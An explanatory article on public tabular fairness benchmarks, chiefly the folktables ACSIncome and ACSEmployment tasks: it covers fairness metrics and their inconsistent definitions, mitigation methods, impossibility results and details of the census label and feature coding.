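# Public tabular benchmarks for evaluating fairness: the ACS census tasks, Student Performance and Bank Marketing

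## How a tabular fairness benchmark works

A tabular fairness benchmark is a public table of records about people that researchers use to check whether a predictive model works equally well for different groups and to test methods for making models fairer. Each row represents one person, and each column records one fact, such as age, schooling or hours worked. One column is the label, the yes-or-no fact that the model learns to predict. Another is a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race, age or marital status, which researchers use to group people when comparing results. The model makes its prediction from the remaining columns, called features, and some researchers also include the sensitive attribute among them.

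Four such datasets are ACSIncome, ACSEmployment, Student Performance and Bank Marketing. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built ACSIncome and ACSEmployment from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, and released them through a Python package called folktables. Student Performance and Bank Marketing come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection started in 1987.

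### Why the data are public, and how researchers split them

Two fairness methods can be compared only if they are tested on the same rows, label and groups. Lenders and employers seldom publish their records, so researchers use whatever public tables include a sensitive attribute. For years they mostly used UCI Adult, an extract of 1994 census data. Ding and colleagues found that more than 300 fairness papers had used it.

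Researchers who use the same data file still have to decide whether to drop rows with missing values or fill them in, where to cut a numerical outcome into "yes" and "no", and whether to merge several racial groups into "majority" and "minority". Earlier studies found that such small choices can change fairness results a good deal. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) therefore released a corpus of 44 tabular datasets, including all four above, with code that sets a default for each of these decisions.

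Researchers then split the rows into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they use only to measure its accuracy and its gaps between groups. Many also set aside a validation set for choosing settings. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), for example, used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for testing and 20% for validation. Because a single random split can give a misleading result by chance, Simson and colleagues repeated every experiment on five different splits.

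### The measures, on an invented example

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 400 of the men and 250 of the women labeled "yes". A model predicts "yes" for 300 of the 400 men labeled "yes" and for 100 of the other men. It predicts "yes" for 150 of the 250 women labeled "yes" and for 50 of the other women.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share truly positive) | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
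| Selection rate (share flagged) | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| True positive rate (share of positives flagged) | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| False positive rate (share of negatives flagged) | 16.7% | 6.7% | 10 points |
| Share of flagged people who are truly positive | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% | 5 points |

The model is more accurate for women, but it misses a larger share of the women who are in the positive class. A larger share of women are in the negative class, and a model that rarely predicts the positive class gets most negatives right. Accuracy by group is therefore a poor guide to which group the errors affect most.

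$Y$ is the true label, $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $A$ is the group, with 1 meaning "yes". The **base rate** of group $a$ is $P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$. The **constant predictor** gives everybody the most common label, so if $p$ is the base rate of the whole table, its accuracy is $\max(p, 1-p)$. In this example it predicts "no" all 2,000 times and is right 1,350 times, or 67.5%. The model is right 1,650 times, or 82.5%, so using the features improves accuracy by 15 percentage points. On some benchmarks the improvement is almost zero. On ACSMobility, another folktables task, the goal is to predict whether a person lived at the same address a year earlier. Ding and colleagues measured an accuracy of 73.6% for the constant predictor and 73.7% for logistic regression, a standard linear model.

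**Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{man}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{woman})$$

The demographic parity difference in the example is 20 points. Under the four-fifths rule, a related test in US employment guidelines, any group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe demographic parity as a stronger version of that rule. The women's rate is half the men's, so the model fails both.

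Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to demographic parity that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues raised in 2012. The first is that a model can satisfy it while selecting carelessly within one group. If the men's predictions stay the same and 400 women are flagged at random, the selection rates match exactly, but only about 100 of those women are truly positive, compared with 300 of the 400 flagged men. The second is that a perfect model violates it when base rates differ. Here, a perfect model would flag 400 men and 250 women, giving a demographic parity difference of 15 points, equal to the gap in base rates.

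Their alternative looks at people whose true label is the same. **Equal opportunity** requires equal true positive rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{man}, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{woman}, Y=1)$$

The equal opportunity difference in the example is 15 points. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where "yes" is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, so a missed positive means a deserving person is turned away. But in data on criminal defendants, "yes" usually means a new arrest, and a high true positive rate does not benefit anyone in the group. Researchers therefore have to justify, for each dataset, whether they treat the positive label as the favourable one.

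**Equalized odds** also requires the equation above to hold for people with $Y=0$, so that false positive rates match. A perfect model satisfies it, but so does the constant predictor, which flags nobody in either group and has no gap on any of these measures. A small gap therefore means little unless the reader also knows how far the model's accuracy is above the floor.

The size of the test set matters as much as the choice of measure. The women's true positive rate is calculated from 250 people and the men's from 400, so the 15-point gap between them has a 95% margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. With a tenth as many people, the margin would be about 23 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. When Ding and colleagues raised the income cut-off on census data, positives became scarce and the uncertainty grew until it was hard to compare methods on equal opportunity.

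### One name, several numbers

Equalized odds involves two gaps, and papers differ in how they combine them into one figure. Cruz and Hardt take the larger, which gives 15 points in the example. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds them, which gives 25 points on a scale that runs to 200. The function in Fairlearn, an open-source Python package, returns the larger gap by default and the mean, 12.5 points, as an option. With more than two groups, the function subtracts the smallest rate from the largest.

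AIF360, another open-source toolkit, has a function for the average odds difference, which subtracts the privileged group's rates from the other group's and keeps the sign. If men are the privileged group, the result is minus 12.5 points. The drawback of keeping the sign is that gaps in opposite directions cancel. A model with a true positive rate 10 points lower for women and a false positive rate 10 points higher would score zero.

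The abbreviations are ambiguous too. Simson and colleagues use EOD for equalized odds difference, while *FairBalance* (2021), a paper on pre-processing, uses it for equal opportunity difference. Both definitions give the same value in the running example, because the larger of its two gaps is the one in true positive rates. Comparing EOD values across two papers therefore requires checking how each one defines the term.

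### Three places to intervene

Deleting the sensitive column rarely makes a model fair, because other columns act as proxies from which the model can recover most of the same information. Researchers instead change the data (pre-processing), the training (in-processing) or the outputs (post-processing). Ding and colleagues tested one well-known method of each kind.

**Learning fair representations (LFR)** changes the data. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace each person's record with a set of probabilities of belonging to a few "prototypes", which are typical points in the same space as the records. The closer a person lies to a prototype, the higher the probability. Training chooses the prototypes so as to minimise

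$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y$$

where $L_z$ measures how differently the two groups spread over the prototypes, $L_x$ how badly one can rebuild the original records from them, and $L_y$ the prediction error. The researcher sets the three weights $A$.

In an example with two prototypes, a graduate on long hours has a predicted chance of "yes" of 0.9 and a school-leaver on short hours has 0.2. If men and women both belong to the graduate prototype with an average probability of 30%, the average prediction is 0.41 for each group, which is demographic parity, at least on average scores. The formula does not include error rates by group, so a paper that scores LFR on equalized odds is testing it on a criterion it was not designed to meet.

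**The reductions method**, which many papers call ExpGrad after its exponentiated gradient algorithm, changes how the model is trained. Agarwal and colleagues treat the task as a game between two players. One picks the model with the lowest total penalty. The other finds the fairness constraint that the model breaks and raises the penalty for breaking it. In the example, the overall selection rate is 30%, with women 10 points below it and men 10 points above. Under a demographic parity constraint, the second player raises the penalties for refusing a woman and for flagging a man, and the first player retrains on the same rows with the new penalties. The rounds continue until neither player can gain much by changing strategy. The result is a mixture of the models from all the rounds, and each prediction comes from one of them drawn at random.

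The method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples, and it needs the sensitive attribute only during training. Its tolerance setting is easy to misread because it limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate. A tolerance of 10 points would therefore accept the original model, despite its 20-point gap between men and women. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, gives the general rule for a close variant, which is that the gap between two groups can reach twice the bound. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method from yes-or-no labels to labels with several classes.

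**Threshold adjustment** changes only the model's outputs. Most models produce a score, and a cut-off turns it into a yes or a no. The example reaches equal opportunity when the women's cut-off is lowered until the model finds 75% of the truly positive women, about 188 instead of 150. This also adds some false positives among women.

Equalized odds is harder, because a single cut-off for each group may not make both error rates match. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing some decisions. If only the yes-or-no answers from the example are available, without scores, the most accurate repair is to withdraw the flag from about 16% of the flagged men and to flag about 8% of the unflagged women, both chosen at random. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 63.2% and a false positive rate of 14.0%, and overall accuracy falls from 82.5% to 78.6%. With scores, the loss is usually smaller,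 because the random choice can be limited to borderline cases.

The method takes little compute and works with any model, but the decision maker must know each person's group and apply different rules to different groups. Agarwal and colleagues criticize the need to know each person's group and add that the method may not find the most accurate fair model. Cruz and Hardt argue from experiments on census data that no other method does better.

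### Calibration against equal error rates

As a side effect, the repair makes a flag less reliable for women than for men. Before it, 75% of flagged men and 75% of flagged women were truly positive. Afterwards, the figure is still 75% for men but 60% for women. No better repair would have avoided this, for arithmetic reasons.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, PPV the share of its flagged members who are truly positive, and TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates. Then

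$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

For the men, this gives a false positive rate of 2/3 × 1/3 × 0.75, or 16.7%, and for the women 1/3 × 1/3 × 0.60, or 6.7%, as in the table. If PPV stays at 75% for both groups and the women's true positive rate rises to the men's 75%, the women's false positive rate becomes 8.3%, half the men's, because the factor $p/(1-p)$ is half as large for the women. As long as the base rates differ and the model makes some mistakes, the two groups cannot have both equal PPV and equal error rates.

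The same conflict appears in scores. If a score is calibrated within groups, about 30% of the men it gives a 30% chance are truly positive, and likewise for the women. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered calibration together with two balance conditions: truly positive people should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should truly negative people. They proved that all three conditions hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. All three can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

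Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The company behind the tool answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data, so both claims could be true.

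*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial way out by separating the score from the decision. It shows that one can sometimes construct calibrated scores that lead to yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. But Chouldechova's equation still applies to those decisions, so if base rates differ, a "yes" will be right more often in the group with more positives, even when the score is calibrated for every group.

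## ACSIncome: predicting who earns more than $50,000

The ACSIncome task is to predict whether a working person's yearly income is above $50,000. Ding and colleagues designed it to replace UCI Adult, and they kept the older dataset's income cut-off and nearly all of its rules about whom to include.

### UCI Adult and its cut-off

UCI Adult has 48,842 rows and 14 features, including age, sex, race, marital status, schooling, occupation and weekly hours. Its label is whether the person makes more than $50,000 a year. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* (1996), Barry Becker extracted the rows from "the 1994 Census database", keeping people over 16 who had an income above $100 and worked some hours each week. Calders and colleagues brought the dataset into fairness research in 2009, partly because it includes sensitive attributes.

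The median income in the United States was $26,000 in 1994, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile. Among Black Americans it was at the 88th percentile, and among women at the 89th. A predictor that always answers "no" is therefore right more often for women and Black people than for the whole population. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression on UCI Adult and found that its accuracy followed the same order. The table compares the two predictors.

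| | Constant "no" (approximate) | Logistic regression | Gain | Share of the constant predictor's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 9 points | 38% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | 3.4 points | 28% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | 3.7 points | 34% |

The gains are rough because the percentiles describe the 1994 population, while the accuracies describe the rows of UCI Adult. They still show why the model looks more accurate for women and Black people, almost all of whom are below the cut-off, where "no" is the right answer. Measured by the errors it removes, the model does somewhat worse for both groups than overall. Ding and colleagues call the higher accuracy for these groups untypical, since machine learning models often perform worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

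### Moving the cut-off

UCI Adult stores income only as above or below $50,000, so testing another cut-off required finding the original records. The repository's description was not enough to identify them, because the Census Bureau publishes several data products. Ding and colleagues followed a hint in the documentation of a related dataset to the yearly income supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. They used the copy distributed by IPUMS, an archive of census microdata.

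That copy had more than 400 candidate variables for the 15 columns of UCI Adult (the 14 features and the label). For each column, the researchers searched for candidates and worked out by hand how the census codes translate into UCI's. They accepted a candidate only if every row of UCI Adult had an exact match on it and on all the variables they had already accepted. Thirteen columns passed. Native country nearly passed, and matched fully once they mapped the codes for Russia and Guyana to "unknown". The last column, "fnlwgt", had no exact match. It is a survey weight that the Census Bureau calculates so that the sample represents the population. UCI Adult lists it as a feature, although it describes the sampling more than the person.

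The reconstruction has 49,531 rows, slightly more than the original, probably because the researchers could not apply Becker's condition on the weight. It also has each person's income in dollars. Ding and colleagues moved the cut-off in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000 and treated each value as a new prediction task. For each task they trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up decision trees that each correct the errors of the trees before. They used 32,094 rows for training and 13,755 for testing. These total 45,849 rows, the same number that *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups* (2025), a study of how anonymizing data affects fairness, reports after cleaning the reconstruction. Ding and colleagues then applied three methods, learning fair representations, the reductions method and threshold adjustment, each set to achieve demographic parity between men and women. In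 a second run, they set the last two to achieve equal opportunity instead.

Models had to give up much more accuracy to meet either fairness criterion when the income cut-off was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. A likely reason is that $25,000 is close to the median. About half of all people earn more than that, so the selection rates of men and women can differ widely, and equalizing them means changing many correct predictions. Few people earn more than $50,000, so fewer correct predictions have to change. A paper that tested a method only on UCI Adult, which uses the $50,000 cut-off, would therefore have reported a smaller loss of accuracy than the same method would cause for the same people at a lower cut-off.

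When the reductions method enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity violation grew steadily as the income cut-off rose, so reducing one gap may also reduce the other at one cut-off but not at the next. At the highest cut-offs, there were too few positives for a useful comparison on equal opportunity.

The researchers chose the weights for learning fair representations by a search at the $50,000 cut-off and used them at every cut-off. This weakens the evidence on that method, because its results at other cut-offs partly reflect settings chosen for a different task. The reductions method's results also depended on the cut-off, even though it ran with its default settings.

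### The American Community Survey and folktables

For the new tasks, Ding and colleagues switched from the Current Population Survey to the much larger American Community Survey (ACS). The Census Bureau sends the ACS to about 3.5 million households a year and asks about ancestry, citizenship, education, employment, language, income, disability and housing. Federal law requires people to answer it, whereas the Current Population Survey is voluntary. People answer online, by mail, by telephone or in an interview.

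The U.S. Census Bureau publishes a sample of individual answers to the American Community Survey (ACS) as the Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS). One year's files cover about 1% of the US population, according to the bureau's *American Community Survey 2019 ACS 1-Year PUMS Files ReadMe* (2020). They contain about two-thirds of the records behind the bureau's published ACS estimates. To keep answers confidential, the bureau names no town or county, and the smallest area in the files is a district of roughly 100,000 people or more. It also rounds incomes, groups uncommon birthplaces together and replaces each very high income with the mean of the high incomes in that state.

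The folktables package turns these files into prediction tasks. Because the data owners restrict redistribution, Ding and colleagues do not distribute a finished table. Instead, the package downloads the census files and applies code that defines the label, the features and the people to include. Users can change any of these. The package comes with five ready-made tasks, each available for the 50 states and Puerto Rico for every year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. The state tables can also be combined into a national one. The datasets leave out the District of Columbia, although the census files include it.

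### The label

A person's label in ACSIncome is "yes" if their total personal income (column PINCP) is above $50,000. Total income includes wages, self-employment income, interest, pensions, Social Security and public assistance, so a retired engineer with a good pension and a few hours of consulting a week can count as a "yes". Cruz and Hardt describe the task as household income prediction, but household income is a separate column in the census files (HINCP), and a spouse's salary does not count toward PINCP.

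Two details of the data make the $50,000 cut-off slightly inexact. The U.S. Census Bureau rounds incomes above $49,999 to the nearest thousand, so a person whose only income was a wage of $50,400 is recorded as having $50,000 and labelled "no". The bureau also publishes a factor for converting incomes to survey-year dollars, because people report what they received over the previous 12 months. The ACSIncome label leaves out this factor, which is 1.013097 for 2018, so a recorded income of $49,500, worth about $50,150 in 2018 dollars, is also labelled "no". This hardly affects comparisons between methods, since they all use the same labels, but some errors near the cut-off are due to rounding.

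Researchers often use a threshold other than $50,000. Fairlearn's *ACSIncome*, a copy of the 2018 national table, keeps income as a number so that users can set their own. *Where to Intervene* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) uses the 16,337 rows for Utah and sets the threshold at their median income, $38,000. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups* also uses the median by default. A constant predictor is right about 50% of the time at the median, and 63.1% of the time at $50,000 in the national data. An accuracy of 78% on "ACSIncome" could therefore be 28 points above this baseline in one paper and 15 in another.

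### Who is in the table, and what the model can use

ACSIncome includes only people who are older than 16, have an income above $100, usually work at least one hour a week, and have a survey weight of at least 1. These conditions are almost the same as the ones Becker used for UCI Adult. They exclude everyone who did not work in the past year, so any gap between men and women in ACSIncome is a gap among people who worked that year.

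The model can use ten features:

| Column | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AGEP | Age | 17 to 99 after filtering |
| COW | Class of worker | 9 codes, such as private company employee or self-employed |
| SCHL | Schooling | 24 levels, from none to a doctorate |
| MAR | Marital status | 5 codes |
| OCCP | Occupation | Over 500 codes |
| POBP | Place of birth | Over 200 codes for US states and foreign countries |
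| RELP | Relationship to the reference person | 18 codes |
| WKHP | Usual weekly hours | 1 to 99 |
| SEX | Sex | 2 codes |
| RAC1P | Race | 9 codes |

UCI Adult also had columns for capital gains and losses, which give direct information about a person's income. ACSIncome's features include neither these columns nor a survey weight.

On the 2018 national data, with 1,664,500 rows, Ding and colleagues measured an accuracy of 63.1% for the constant predictor, 77.1% for logistic regression and 79.7% for gradient boosting. The features therefore add 14 to 17 points, far more than on ACSMobility. The constant predictor's accuracy implies that 36.9% of the rows are positive, compared with roughly a quarter in 1994. The classes are now much more balanced because the cut-off stayed at $50,000 over those 24 years.

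These accuracies are baselines that a careful researcher can beat. Ding and colleagues used a standard software library's default settings, a random split of 80% for training and 20% for testing, and at most 100,000 rows from any one state. California has 195,665 rows, according to *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), so the cap removed almost half of them. The researchers also rescaled every feature to the same mean and spread, and they don't mention splitting category codes into separate yes-or-no columns. If the codes went in as plain numbers, logistic regression had to treat marital status as a quantity from 1 (married) to 5 (never married), and occupation as one with hundreds of steps. This would hurt decision trees less, because they can split such a scale in several places. Part of the 2.6-point difference between the two models may come from this.

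### The codes for sex, marital status, race and relationship

| Column | Codes |
|---|---|
| SEX | 1 male; 2 female |
| MAR | 1 married; 2 widowed; 3 divorced; 4 separated; 5 never married or under 15 |
| RAC1P | One race only: White (1), Black (2), American Indian (3), Alaska Native (4), Asian (6), Pacific Islander, including Native Hawaiian (7), any other single race (8); American Indian or Alaska Native people whom codes 3 and 4 do not cover, with no other race (5); more than one race (9) |
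| RELP | 0 reference person; 1 husband or wife; 2 to 4 child (by birth, by adoption or from a partner's earlier relationship); 5 sibling; 6 parent; 7 grandchild; 8 parent-in-law; 9 child-in-law; 10 any more distant relative; 11 lodger; 12 housemate; 13 unmarried partner; 14 foster child; 15 anyone else who is not related; 16 resident of an institution; 17 resident of other group quarters |

The age filter leaves nobody under 15 in ACSIncome, so code 5 of MAR always means never married. Codes 16 and 17 of RELP are for people who live outside ordinary households, in places such as prisons and nursing homes (16) or college dormitories, barracks and shelters (17).

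*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* calls the SEX column "perceived gender", but the column contains respondents' own survey answers, not an observer's judgment.

**Relationship as a proxy.** RELP records how each person is related to the reference person, the household member whom the survey uses as its point of comparison. Deleting MAR doesn't fully remove marital status from the data if RELP stays. Code 1 marks the reference person's spouse, so everyone with that code is married. A son- or daughter-in-law very probably is too, and an unmarried partner is not married to the reference person. In a married couple that heads a household, RELP reveals only one spouse's marriage, because the other spouse is the reference person and has code 0, which people who live alone also have.

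Sex is harder to recover. UCI Adult's relationship column has separate values for "Husband" and "Wife", so deleting the sex column there does almost nothing to hide the sex of people with those values. RELP merges the two. A model could still infer sex from RELP combined with other columns, such as weekly hours and especially occupation, since many jobs employ mostly men or mostly women. A researcher can measure how well the other nine columns reveal sex by training a classifier to predict SEX from them. If it does much better than a constant guess, the income model still has access to information about sex after SEX is deleted.

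**Merging race groups.** Most papers do not compare all nine race groups. Ding and colleagues compare White and Black people in their experiments by race. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) gives the shares for California in 2018 as 62% White, 17% Asian and 5% Black, and groups everyone else as "other minorities". The remaining six codes share about 16% of the rows. Software limits are another reason to merge groups. Angelozzi and Arcolezi built their benchmark on AIF360, whose fairness interventions natively support only sensitive attributes with two values.

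Merging racial groups can hide a gap. Suppose a model correctly identifies 70% of White high earners, 80% of Asian high earners and 50% of Black high earners. If the numbers of Asian and Black high earners are proportional to the groups' shares of California's population, the two groups together have a true positive rate of about 73%. Comparing this merged group with White people shows a small gap in the merged group's favour, although the model misses half of the Black high earners.

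Reporting results for each group separately makes them less precise. A 20% test set from California has about 39,000 rows, about 2,000 of them for Black people. If 37% of each group earn more than $50,000, as in the national data, and the true positive rate is about 60%, the gap in that rate between White and Black people has a 95% margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points. For men and women, who each make up half of the California rows, the margin is about 1.6 points. In a small state, the rarer race codes may have only a handful of people each. Ding, Hardt and colleagues warn in the package's datasheet that tests on so few people can give "the illusion of 'checking a box' for fairness".

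### Survey weights

Each person in PUMS has a weight, PWGTP, roughly the number of Americans that person represents. The U.S. Census Bureau tells users to apply it whenever they generate statistics about individuals. ACSIncome uses it only as a filter, requiring a value of at least 1. This filter removes no one from the 2018 data, where PWGTP ranges from 1 to 9,999 according to the bureau's data dictionary for that year, hosted by IPUMS USA.

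The published accuracies count every row equally. Ding and colleagues' confidence intervals for these accuracies assume a simple count of right and wrong predictions, which would not suit weighted data. According to their datasheet, users should take the weights into account if the sample is meant to represent the US population. The constant predictor's 63.1% accuracy is therefore the share of rows at or below $50,000, which may differ from the share of American workers at or below that income.

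The difference between plain and weighted accuracy depends on how much more often a model is wrong about people with large weights. Suppose a model is right for 85% of 500 people with a weight of 50 and for 75% of 500 people with a weight of 150. Its plain accuracy is 80% and its weighted accuracy is 77.5%. Both measures may well rank two fairness methods in the same order when the methods run on the same rows. But the weights are necessary to claim that a model treats American women worse than American men by a given number of points.

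The weights also matter for the margins of error, because the Census Bureau samples housing units, and people from one household are not independent draws. The bureau supplies 80 further sets of weights, called replicate weights, for this purpose. The user first calculates the quantity of interest $x$ with PWGTP, then calculates it again with each replicate set to get $x_1, \dots, x_{80}$, and finally takes

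$$\text{Var}(x) = \frac{4}{80}\sum_{r=1}^{80}(x_r - x)^2$$

The standard error is the square root of the estimated variance. A researcher can let $x$ be a gap in true positive rates on a test set. The raw census file that folktables downloads includes the weights, but the ready-made task drops them.

### After 2018

In 2019 the Census Bureau replaced RELP with a new column, RELSHIPP, whose codes run from 20 to 38. RELSHIPP separates opposite-sex from same-sex spouses and does the same for unmarried partners. According to the bureau's *Changes to the Relationship to Householder Question*, this corrects known problems in its data on same-sex couples. The bureau also dropped the category of roomer or boarder, because many people in its tests could not tell it from a housemate, and renumbered every remaining answer to avoid confusion. The codes for MAR and SEX are the same in the 2018 and 2021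 dictionaries.

The original ACSIncome definition uses the RELP column, so anyone working with newer data has to rebuild it first. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, offers a tool for this, documented in *Recode relshipp to relp in ACS microdata*. The conversion can recombine the two spouse categories, but it cannot identify who would have answered "roomer or boarder".

Ding and colleagues document the years 2014 to 2018, and the loader in a second toolkit, DataResponsibly's *ACSIncomeDataset*, also stops at 2018. The survey has continued, and IPUMS USA's *Family Interrelationship Variables* lists the one-year file for 2024 as available. The standard version of ACSIncome is already eight years old, and so is its $50,000 threshold, whose real value falls each year with inflation.

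The columns are not perfectly stable even within the supported range. The bureau revised its occupation codes in 2018 and publishes tables for converting the earlier ones. A model trained on the old codes can therefore misinterpret some jobs in the 2018 data, which matters when a study trains on one year and tests on another.

### What sex and marital status allow a researcher to test

SEX has two codes, which allow all the comparisons between men and women in the previous section, and both groups are large enough for precise estimates. The dataset does not specify a decision that the prediction would inform, so a paper has to choose one before it can call a "yes" favourable. Missed positives would matter most if a lender used the prediction to offer credit, while false positives would matter most if a charity used it to decide who does not need help.

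A researcher should also report the base rate for each sex alongside any gap between the sexes. Base rates in ACSIncome vary with the state, the year and the income cut-off, so those from one paper cannot be assumed to apply to another.

Marital status offers more choices. The simplest is to compare married people with everyone else, which suits software that needs two groups. But this combines widowed, divorced, separated and never-married people, with the same risk as merging race groups. Comparing all five codes avoids that, but a measure that subtracts the smallest rate from the largest may then depend mostly on the smallest group. Someone who lives with an unmarried partner may be coded as never married or divorced, and only RELP code 13 shows that they share a home.

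Testing sex and marital status together can reveal gaps that separate tests miss. Suppose there are 100 people with high incomes in each of four groups, and a model correctly identifies 80 of the married men, 60 of the unmarried men, 60 of the married women and 80 of the unmarried women. The true positive rate is then 70% for men, for women, for married people and for unmarried people. The separate tests therefore show no gap, even though the model misses twice as many married women as married men.

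Age makes results on marital status harder to interpret. Never-married workers tend to be younger, and younger workers tend to earn less, so age explains part of any difference in base rates between married and never-married people. ACSIncome has enough rows to check this by comparing people of similar age, such as those in their forties.

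## ACSEmployment: predicting who is at work

The ACSEmployment task is to predict whether a person worked in the week before answering the survey, using information such as age, schooling, family situation and health. It uses the same census files and package as ACSIncome, but includes people who did not work in the past year, whom ACSIncome leaves out. Most of its "no" labels come from students, retired people and parents at home.

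### What counts as a "yes"

The label comes from the column ESR (employment status recode), which the Census Bureau derives from several survey answers. Ding and colleagues set the label to "yes" if ESR equals 1 and to "no" otherwise.

| ESR | Meaning | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civilian employed, at work | A nurse who worked last week | Yes |
| 2 | Civilian employed, with a job but not at work | A woman on leave after childbirth | No |
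| 3 | Unemployed | A laid-off welder looking for a job | No |
| 4 | Armed forces, at work | A soldier on base | No |
| 5 | Armed forces, with a job but not at work | A soldier on leave | No |
| 6 | Not in the labour force | A retired man of 75, a student without a job, a parent at home | No |
| Blank | Under 16 | A child of five | No, if the row is in the table |

The survey asks about the previous week, and one hour of paid work is enough for code 1. Code 2 is for people temporarily absent from a job, with vacation, illness and maternity leave given as examples in the questionnaire. Code 3 is for people without a job who either looked for one in the past four weeks and could have started, or are waiting for an employer to recall them from a layoff. According to IPUMS USA's *EMPSTAT*, the labour force consists of people who are working or seeking work. Everyone else aged 16 or over has code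 6. IPUMS USA notes that the Census Bureau changed these questions in 2008, before the years that folktables covers (2014 to 2018).

A woman on leave after childbirth has a job, but ACSEmployment gives her the same label as someone who has never worked. No column in the task records a recent birth, so a model cannot distinguish her from a colleague of the same age, schooling and family situation who was at work. It will probably predict "yes" for both, and the evaluation will count her "yes" as a false positive even though she has a job. Such leave therefore slightly raises the false positive rate for women.

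The retired man of 75 and the student both have code 6, but either would have code 1 if they had worked for pay in a hardware store on Saturday morning. A parent at home has code 6 no matter how many hours of unpaid child care they did that week. Since more women than men stay at home with children, part of the gap in base rates between the sexes reflects how families divide paid and unpaid work.

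Members of the armed forces are a special case because the model can identify them from the feature MIL, which has a code for people now on active duty. These people all have ESR 4 or 5, so a model can learn that the code always means "no", even though they have full-time jobs.

People looking for work are a small part of the "no" group. The US unemployment rate in 2018 was about 4%. At that rate, there would be about 60,000 job-seekers alongside the roughly 1.47 million people at work in that year's table, or roughly one in twenty of the adults labelled "no". NannyML's *US Census Employment dataset*, a tutorial for a model-monitoring tool, describes the two labels as "employed" and "unemployed", but "unemployed" is wrong for almost everyone in the "no" group. The task mostly tests whether a model can tell workers from people who are not looking for work.

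Counting codes 1, 2, 4 and 5 as "yes" instead would match the ordinary meaning of having a job. Also dropping people with code 6 would leave only those who have a job or want one, which is closer to the question of who gets hired. But always predicting "yes" would then be right about 96% of the time, and with so few job-seekers, false positive rates would be difficult to measure in small groups.

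### The features

| Subject | Columns |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, race | AGEP, SEX, RAC1P |
| Schooling | SCHL |
| Family | MAR (marital status), RELP (relationship to the reference person), ESP (parents' employment status), GCL (grandparents living with grandchildren) |
| Origin and residence | CIT (citizenship), NATIVITY (born in the US or abroad), ANC (whether the person reported one ancestry or several), MIG (whether the person moved in the past year) |
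| Military service | MIL |
| Disability | DIS (any disability), DEAR (hearing), DEYE (vision), DREM (cognitive difficulty) |

These are the 17 features in Ding and colleagues' published list. The package produces only 16 because it leaves out GCL, as the output in NannyML's tutorial shows. The features don't include occupation, weekly hours or income, which would largely reveal whether a person is employed.

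Many people have no value in some columns. For example, ESP applies only to children living with their parents. According to the package's datasheet, it usually replaces missing values with -1, but NannyML's output has 0 in those places. Neither number is otherwise a code in ESP or MIL, so the difference has little effect on a decision tree, but it changes the input of a linear model that treats codes as quantities.

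### The 2018 figures and the age filter

On the 2018 national data, Ding and colleagues report 3,236,107 rows and these accuracies:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Gain over the constant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor | 56.7% | |
| Logistic regression | 74.3% | 17.6 points |
| Gradient boosting | 78.5% | 21.8 points |

The features help more here than in ACSIncome. Gradient boosting also has a larger lead over logistic regression, 4.2 points compared with 2.6 in ACSIncome. Age is a likely reason, because employment rises through the twenties and falls steeply after sixty. Decision trees can fit both the rise and the fall, but a logistic regression with age as a single number can only represent a steady change in one direction.

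According to the paper, the table includes only people older than 16 and younger than 90 with a survey weight of at least 1. But its 3.2 million rows are too many for that description. The census files cover about 1% of a population of 327 million, so the table has nearly everyone in them, including the children. NannyML's output confirms that the package does not apply the age filter, because the first five rows for Massachusetts in 2014 include two five-year-olds, both with the label "no".

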